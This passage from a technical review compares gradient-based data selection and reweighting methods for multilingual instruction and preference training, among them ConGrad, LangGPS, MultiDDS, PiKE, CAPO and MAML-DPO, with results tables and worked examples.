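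The paper by Su and colleagues also shows why quotas matter. Half of their examples were school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and half were general instructions (Dolly), and the target was mathematics. The 1,000 highest-scoring examples were all mathematics problems with prompts of similar length. Training on them gave 26.3% accuracy on the mathematics test, compared with 38.9% for 1,000 random examples. Selecting by the same scores, but with equal quotas for the two sources and for four ranges of prompt length, gave 55.3%. In a smaller test, accuracy was 41.0% with quotas for source alone and 65.5% with both kinds of quota. ConGrad has quotas for languages but not for prompt length.

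They also retrained models on identical selections and found a standard deviation of 4.25 points between runs. That is larger than ConGrad's 2.6-point lead over the reward-margin filter on Llama, though it comes from a different test and a different kind of training.

### Instruction data in many languages

Ye, Feng and colleagues (2025) ran one of the broader multilingual tests that include LESS in *LangGPS*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on selections from 97,696 instruction examples in 31 languages and tested the models on six benchmarks covering 22 languages. They also introduced a filter that runs before LESS or another selection method and keeps the examples that the model most clearly separates by language.

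The filter takes the model's internal representation of each example and computes two distances. The distance $a$ is the average distance to other examples in the same language, and $b$ is the average distance to examples in the nearest other language. The separability score is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

which runs from -1 to 1. An example with $a=2$ and $b=3$ scores 0.33. Within each language, the filter keeps the examples with the highest scores, and the other method then makes the final selection of 1%, 3% or 5% of the data.

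The filter helped mainly on tests of understanding. When the final selection was random, the filter raised the average score on XStoryCloze, a test of choosing the right ending for a story, from 55.4 to 64.6. On XLSum, a summarisation test, the score rose only from 22.5 to 22.9. Ye and colleagues also report larger benefits for low-resource languages.

Ye and colleagues got better models by favouring examples that are distinctive to a language, while ConGrad favours examples that push the model in a direction the languages share. These results don't strictly contradict the idea behind ConGrad, because an example can have a distinctive representation and still have a gradient that helps other languages. Ye and colleagues also think that the less separable examples act as bridges between languages. But their results are a reason to doubt that the most widely shared examples are always the most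 useful.

### A safety filter that removed more English

Reddy and colleagues used a target set to find data to remove rather than keep, because fine-tuning on harmless-looking instructions can weaken a model's safety training. Their target set was 43,469 unsafe responses from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. They scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a popular instruction dataset, by how similar their gradients were to those of the unsafe responses, and removed the most similar 20%.

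To make this practical, the method computed gradients with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, used only its last four blocks of layers, and compressed each layer's gradient to 64 numbers. Scoring the dataset took about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. The table shows how often an attack succeeded against three small models, averaged over three training runs. The attack adds an optimised string of tokens to a harmful request.

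| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Olmo-2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% |
| Random 20% removed | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% |
| 20% removed by a judge model | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% |
| 20% removed by gradient | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% |

The gradient filter clearly detected something that a judge reading the text did not. Reddy and colleagues report that it also removed English examples 1.46 times as often as those in other languages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and 1.73 times as often from Aya, a multilingual dataset. Only 6.7% of the Aya examples were in English, and the filter removed 11.7% of Aya overall, so it must have removed about a fifth of the English examples and a ninth of the rest.

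The gap in WildChat may be wider than a factor of 1.46. The appendix of *Follow the Gradient* also defines these ratios relative to the whole collection's average removal rate, and it puts every other major language at 0.26 to 0.65 times that average. These figures are consistent only if 1.46 is relative to the average too, in which case the filter removed English conversations at more than twice the rate of any other major language.

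Reddy and colleagues were surprised by this, because other research has found that fine-tuning on non-English data can harm safety. They suggest that Tulu 3's unusually clean data may be the reason, and they call their findings about the removed data only suggestive. A simpler explanation is that the unsafe target responses are in English. Two English texts share vocabulary and grammar, which could make their gradients more similar whatever their content. Using only the last blocks of layers could strengthen the effect, since those layers are closest to where the model chooses the next word. Translating the target set into Chinese and scoring the data again would test this explanation. If Chinese examples then had the highest removal rate, the filter would be responding partly to language.

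If that explanation is right, an English target set would distort multilingual selection whether it is used to remove data or to keep it. A filter that removes data similar to bad English examples would miss comparable data in other languages, and one that keeps data similar to good English examples would keep too much English. The attack results can't show whether safety improved in other languages, because the harmful requests came from an English benchmark.

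### Influence scores for preference pairs

LESS and the methods that build on it score single responses, but the same calculation works for preference pairs. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives an influence score for DPO that reduces to the inner product between a pair's gradient and the average gradient of a validation set of preferences. A high score means that training the model to prefer one response in the pair over the other moves it in the same direction as training on the validation preferences.

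This inner product keeps the weight $\beta\sigma(-m)$, which cancels out of ConGrad's cosine, so it gives higher scores to helpful pairs that the model still orders wrongly. Mislabelled pairs also get extreme scores, though these scores should mostly be negative if the validation labels are right. The paper warns that selection can overfit to the validation set, because the score is computed as if that set were a perfect guide.

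*ProDS* (2025) uses preference data only in the target set. It builds DPO pairs for the target task from responses that GPT-4 has scored, then uses the gradients of these pairs to choose ordinary instruction data. It aims to select training examples that push the model towards the better responses and away from the worse ones.

Neither approach seems to have a published test on multilingual preference pairs with a target set for each language. Li and colleagues did not compare ConGrad with an influence score. LangGPS and *Follow the Gradient* covered many languages, but with instruction data. It is therefore unknown whether a consensus gradient selects better multilingual preference pairs than a target set, or whether an English target set can select good Korean pairs.

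A direct comparison would need some human-labelled pairs in each language, though perhaps not many. If preference pairs in text are about as noisy as the question-answering pairs in Rao and Rachuri's study, the average gradient over 24 pairs would have a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with the true average for its language. Ten languages would then need 240 labelled pairs. If the pairs were as noisy as those for image generation, the same accuracy would take nearly 1,600.

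## Reweighting languages and preference pairs

A filter keeps or drops each example. Other methods keep all the data and change how much each language or preference pair counts. Languages are usually reweighted with a sampling temperature $\tau$. If language $i$ makes up a share $q_i$ of the data, training samples it with a probability proportional to $q_i^{1/\tau}$. With $\tau = 1$, languages keep their natural shares, and as $\tau$ grows, the shares move closer to equal. For example, two languages with 90% and 10% of the data get 61% and 39% of the samples at $\tau = 5$. This method ignores how the languages affect one another, and developers have to guess the value of $\tau$.

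### MultiDDS: sampling languages by gradient agreement

Wang, Tsvetkov and Neubig (2020), in *Balancing Training for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, replaced the fixed temperature with weights that the system learns during training. Their method, MultiDDS, gives each language an adjustable number $\psi_i$ and samples it with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\psi_i}}{\sum_k e^{\psi_k}} .$$

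Every so often, MultiDDS computes a reward for each language. The reward is the cosine similarity between the gradient on a batch of the language's training data and the average gradient on held-out development data from all the languages:

$$R(i) = \cos\big(\nabla \mathcal L_{\text{dev}},\, \nabla \mathcal L_i\big).$$

It then raises the numbers of languages with high rewards:

$$\psi \leftarrow \psi + \lambda \sum_i R(i)\, \nabla_\psi \log P(i),$$

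where $\lambda$ is a step size. Working out the derivative gives the change for a single language $k$:

$$\psi_k \leftarrow \psi_k + \lambda\Big[R(k) - P(k)\sum_i R(i)\Big].$$

If the rewards are positive and constant, the updates stop when each language's sampling share equals its share of the total reward. If there are two languages and the total reward is positive, a language whose reward stays negative is sampled less and less until it is almost never sampled.

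In the earlier example, languages A and B have gradients $(3,0)$ and $(-0.6,0.8)$. If the development gradients are the same as the training gradients, their average is $(1.2,0.4)$, and the rewards are 0.95 for A and -0.32 for B. If A starts with 80% of the samples and $\lambda = 1$, one update raises its share to 91%. A joint step on the average gradient already raises B's loss, and the MultiDDS update reduces the share of training samples from B.

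Wang and colleagues found this reward unstable with many languages. They tested a second version, MultiDDS-S, which computes the cosine with each language's development gradient separately and averages the results. The rewards for A and B both become $(1-0.6)/2 = 0.2$, and the same update now lowers A's share from 80% to 76%. Besides reducing noise, the change therefore stops a language with a long gradient from dominating the development average.

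Both versions were tested on two sets of eight languages, one made up of related pairs, such as Slovak and Czech, and the other of diverse languages. The table shows average BLEU scores.

| Sampling | Related, into English | Diverse, into English | Related, from English | Diverse, from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 22.63 | 24.81 | 15.54 | 16.86 |
| Temperature 5 | 24.00 | 26.01 | 16.61 | 17.94 |
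| Natural shares | 24.88 | 26.68 | 15.49 | 16.79 |
| MultiDDS | 25.26 | 26.65 | 17.17 | 18.40 |
| MultiDDS-S | 25.52 | 27.00 | 17.32 | 18.24 |

No fixed rule was best in both directions, but MultiDDS-S beat the best fixed rule in every column by 0.3 to 0.7 points. Training with it took about 20 hours instead of 19. Runs with different random seeds varied by only 0.1 to 0.2 points on the diverse languages, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. But the comparison included only three fixed settings, and Xin and colleagues later showed that fixed weights can do well in translation when they are tuned.

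Among the diverse languages, MultiDDS reduced Korean's weight the most, even though Korean had the most data. This did little harm, as MultiDDS-S scored 0.1 points lower than the best fixed rule on Korean into English and 0.4 points higher on English into Korean.

### Mixture-of-Skills: the same update without gradients

*Mixture-of-Skills* (Wu, Vu and colleagues, 2024) applied this update rule to fine-tuning language models, balancing four datasets (mathematics, medicine, general conversation and standard language tasks) instead of languages. Vu and co-author Haffari later worked on ConGrad.

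They replaced the gradient cosine with rewards that need no development data. One reward is the average similarity between the model's internal representations of a dataset and those of all the datasets. The other compares the fine-tuned model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts the text) with the original model's, so datasets on which the model has improved least get more samples. A moving average smooths both rewards.

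On Llama-3-8B, the best version averaged 63.85 over two benchmarks, compared with 61.77 for MultiDDS and 61.40 for the best fixed temperature. MultiDDS did worse on the smaller models. On Gemma-2B it scored 41.11, while the three fixed temperatures scored between 41.86 and 43.95. Its success in translation evidently didn't transfer reliably to fine-tuning on different skills. Li and colleagues had little success on Llama with a related baseline that sampled languages by reward margin.

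### PiKE: mixing languages when gradients rarely conflict

*PiKE* starts from the observation that gradient conflict is rare in large-scale pretraining. Its multilingual evidence comes from a 1-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on English, Hindi, German, Chinese, French and Arabic. The cosine similarities between the languages' gradients started high and fell during training, though English and German stayed closely aligned. The paper reports that the cosines seldom fell below -0.1 but does not give the percentage of steps with conflict.

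Finding that the average cosine was seldom below -0.1 is weaker than finding that it was seldom negative. The average pairwise cosine between six languages' gradients cannot fall below -0.2, so -0.1 is a fairly generous threshold. Even a cosine of -0.1 can matter when one language's gradient is much longer than another's. In a smaller English-Hindi experiment, however, PCGrad did about as well as plain mixing, as expected if there was little conflict to remove.

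PiKE ignores the angles between gradients and uses two other quantities. The first is the squared length of each language's gradient, which indicates how fast its loss could fall. The second is the variance $\sigma_k^2$ of the gradients of single examples, which indicates how noisy training on that language is. Every 1,000 steps, PiKE updates each language's share $w_k$ of the batch,

$$w_k \leftarrow w_k \exp\Big(\zeta_1 \|\nabla\mathcal L_k\|^2 - \frac{\zeta_2}{2b}\,\sigma_k^2\Big),$$

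and rescales the shares so that they add up to 1. Here $b$ is the batch size, and $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ are constants that the developer tunes.

For A and B, the squared gradient lengths are 9 and 1. If the noise and starting shares are equal and $\zeta_1 = 0.025$ (a value the paper tried), PiKE raises A's share to 55%. PCGrad instead gives extra weight to B, which has the shorter gradient. Favoring the longer gradient makes sense when the languages help one another, but here it increases the harm to B.

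The theory behind PiKE allows for mild conflict. With six languages, its bound on how much a step lowers the total loss holds if no two languages' gradients have a cosine below -0.1 and each language fills more than about 6% of the batch. If any language has a smaller share, even this mild conflict can violate the bound's conditions. The bound covers only the total loss, so it doesn't guarantee that every language improves.

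In an experiment with three languages, results for one of them got much worse. The table compares 1-billion-parameter models on perplexity, where lower is better, and on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending from four options.

| Method | Perplexity, English | Perplexity, Hindi | Perplexity, German | HellaSwag, English | HellaSwag, Hindi | HellaSwag, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
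| Equal shares | 11.13 | 4.45 | 9.29 | 28.1 | 27.1 | 27.6 |
| PiKE | 9.49 | 5.32 | 13.87 | 33.0 | 27.2 | 26.2 |
| Fair-PiKE | 10.14 | 4.93 | 9.49 | 31.3 | 27.3 | 28.1 |

PiKE improved English but raised German perplexity by half. Its higher average accuracy came almost entirely from English, and the Hindi and German scores were barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Fair-PiKE, a variant that gives more weight to languages with high losses, avoided most of the damage to German. Giving one language more of the batch leaves less for the others, so a language can lose performance even when its gradients don't conflict with theirs.

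These results come from pretraining, so they don't refute filtering by conflict in preference training. During pretraining, gradients from different languages probably share a large component, because the model is still learning to predict text in general. A DPO gradient is the difference between the gradients of two responses to the same prompt in the same language, so much of what the responses share may cancel, and the remainder could agree less between languages. The Llama-3-8B fine-tuning runs described earlier often produced negative cosines, which also shows that pretraining is a poor guide to later stages.

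PiKE does mean that ConGrad's explanation needs evidence, though. If the languages' average gradients rarely conflict in DPO either, projecting them can't explain ConGrad's gain. The cosines between the ten averages in each round would show how often they conflict.

### CAPO: weighting pairs by confidence

DPO already weights each pair through the scalar factor in its gradient. Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal (2025), in *CAPO*, argue that this factor treats languages unfairly because it depends on the difference between two log-probabilities, which changes in size when a tokeniser splits one language into more tokens. They add a ratio, which stays the same if both log-probabilities double.

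Write $p_c$ and $p_r$ for the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses under the model in training. CAPO drops the reference model and uses the loss

$$\ell = -\log\sigma(z), \qquad z = \beta(p_c - p_r) + \alpha\,\frac{p_c}{p_r}.$$

They set $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 2$. If training treats the ratio as a fixed confidence weight and doesn't differentiate through it, the gradient is

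$$\nabla\ell = \beta\,\sigma(-z)\,\big[\nabla p_r - \nabla p_c\big].$$

The bracket is the same as in DPO. The ratio changes only the factor in front of it, which scales the gradient's length. ConGrad's cosine doesn't depend on that factor, so two pairs can get the same ConGrad score even if CAPO gives one ten times the weight of the other. CAPO can reduce the weight of a conflicting pair, but the pair's gradient will still conflict.

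The table shows the factor for three pairs, with and without the ratio.

| Log-probability, chosen | Log-probability, rejected | Ratio | Factor without ratio | Factor with ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -80 | -100 | 0.80 | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| -90 | -90 | 1.00 | 0.050 | 0.012 |
| -100 | -80 | 1.25 | 0.088 | 0.038 |

When the model clearly favours the chosen response, the ratio falls below 1, as in the first row, because log-probabilities are negative. Pokharel and colleagues say it rises, which is true for the positive rewards in their worked example.

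The ratio is close to 1 for most pairs, so it mainly adds about 2 to $z$. All three factors shrink, but the pair that the model orders wrongly now counts 14 times as much as the one it orders correctly, up from 7 times. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that CAPO is robust to noisy labels. A mislabelled pair often looks like the last row, because a good model prefers the response labelled as worse.

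The direction does change if training differentiates through the ratio, and the published formula doesn't settle which version the experiments used. The gradient is then

$$\nabla\ell = \sigma(-z)\left[\Big(\beta + \frac{\alpha\,p_c}{p_r^2}\Big)\nabla p_r - \Big(\beta + \frac{\alpha}{p_r}\Big)\nabla p_c\right].$$

For the pairs in the table, the two coefficients are within 10% of each other, so the direction barely changes. But for short responses, if both log-probabilities are -20, both coefficients are zero and the pair contributes nothing to the gradient. If both are -10, the coefficients are negative, and a training step makes the chosen response *less* likely relative to the rejected one. Such cases could easily occur, since a 40-token translation in which each token has a probability of 0.7 has a log-probability of about -14.

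### What CAPO's experiments show

Pokharel and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on translations from English into Arabic, Italian, Dutch, Turkish, Ukrainian, Vietnamese, German and Chinese, with 100 preference pairs per language. The chosen response is a machine translation that a person corrected, and the rejected response is the uncorrected version. These labels should be cleaner than those in self-rewarding training, so the experiments hardly test robustness to wrong labels.

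On held-out pairs, CAPO gave the corrected translation the higher probability more often than DPO did, by 16% on average, except on the pairs labeled English. The table gives scores on multilingual MT-Bench, where GPT-4-Turbo rates answers in conversations from 1 to 10. SimPO, which also uses no reference model, divides each log-probability by the length of the response.

| Language | Before training | DPO | SimPO | CAPO |
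|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.83 | 8.12 | 6.49 | 8.08 |
| German | 7.43 | 7.01 | 7.25 | 7.07 |
| Italian | 6.80 | 7.16 | 6.87 | 7.39 |
| Chinese | 6.55 | 6.60 | 6.87 | 7.62 |
| French | 7.01 | 6.93 | 6.72 | 7.40 |
| Spanish | 6.73 | 7.07 | 7.72 | 7.09 |
| Japanese | 6.85 | 6.71 | 6.75 | 7.18 |
| Average | 7.03 | 7.09 | 6.95 | 7.40 |

CAPO has the highest average, but Chinese alone accounts for nearly half of its lead over DPO, and each language has only 80 test samples. GPT-4o chose CAPO's summaries over DPO's in most languages, but a typical win rate was 56%, or 28 of the 50 articles per language.

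The DPO baseline may also be weak. DPO trained for 50 steps, one pass over 800 pairs in batches of 16, and ended only 0.06 points above the untrained model. CAPO both adds the ratio and removes the reference model, so the comparison can't show which change helped. Training CAPO with $\alpha = 0$ would separate the two effects. CAPO's lower training loss isn't evidence of better learning, because adding 2 to $z$ lowers the loss on an undecided pair from 0.69 to 0.13 before the model has learned anything.

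### Meta-learning a starting point

A language with only 100 preference pairs has too little data for reweighting to help much. In *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, Lin, Son and colleagues (2026) instead use the other languages to find a good starting point, then train on the 100 pairs from there. They adapt MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning, a 2017 method for learning new tasks from few examples) to DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback.

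MAML-DPO takes a trial step on one batch from a language and measures the loss on a second batch from the *same* language. It changes the starting parameters $\theta$ to make that second loss low, averaged over languages. With a trial step of size $\epsilon$ and batch gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$, the quantity it minimises is approximately

$$\mathcal L_2(\theta - \epsilon g_1) \approx \mathcal L_2(\theta) - \epsilon\,\langle g_1, g_2\rangle .$$

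Meta-training therefore favours parameters at which the gradients of two batches from one language point in similar directions, so that a step on a few examples also helps with others. The inner product of the two gradients measures this alignment, just as it measures gradient conflict between languages. The final stage trains a separate model on each target language alone, so target languages can't interfere with one another at that stage.

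Lin and colleagues meta-trained on four Romance languages at a time, using 12,000 preference pairs per language from Okapi, a dataset translated from English. The table shows Gemma3-270M's win rates against the untrained model, as judged by a reward model, after training on 100 pairs in each new language. The multitask baseline trains on the same four languages without the trial step, then on the same 100 pairs.

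| Target language | DPO on 100 pairs only | Multitask, then DPO | MAML-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 53.7 | 61.1 | 75.4 |
| Slovak | 64.0 | 70.0 | 79.7 |
| Indonesian | 49.0 | 63.6 | 76.9 |
| Malayalam | 54.0 | 57.3 | 65.0 |
| Kannada | 59.3 | 57.4 | 78.4 |

Plain DPO trains on far less data, so the multitask baseline is the fairer comparison. MAML-DPO led that baseline by 8 to 21 points. When the target was itself a Romance language, the lead was under one point in French and Catalan but about 20 in Romanian. On the multilingual model BLOOM-7.1B, the lead was 1.4 points in French, 2.3 in Catalan and 4.6 in Romanian. With 40,000 target pairs, the multitask baseline was ahead on BLOOM by 2 to 3 points in all three languages, but MAML-DPO still led on Gemma by 4 to 10 points.

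The choice of source languages made little difference. For French, meta-training on Romance languages worked about as well as meta-training on Vietnamese, Indonesian, Arabic and Hindi, or on Chinese, Bengali, Malayalam and Kannada. The training data in these languages was translated from one English dataset, so most of the preferences were the same by construction, and the judge learned from that dataset too. The result may mean that preferences carry over well between distant languages, but it provides little evidence about preferences that differ between communities.

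No published study compares either method with ConGrad. Pokharel and colleagues don't cite ConGrad, although its preprint appeared eight months before CAPO. Lin and colleagues cite it as complementary but don't use it as a baseline. Comparing ConGrad directly with MAML-DPO would be awkward because ConGrad produces one model for all its languages, while MAML-DPO produces one per target language. A more natural test would use ConGrad to filter the four source languages in the multitask baseline, then train on the same 100 target pairs.
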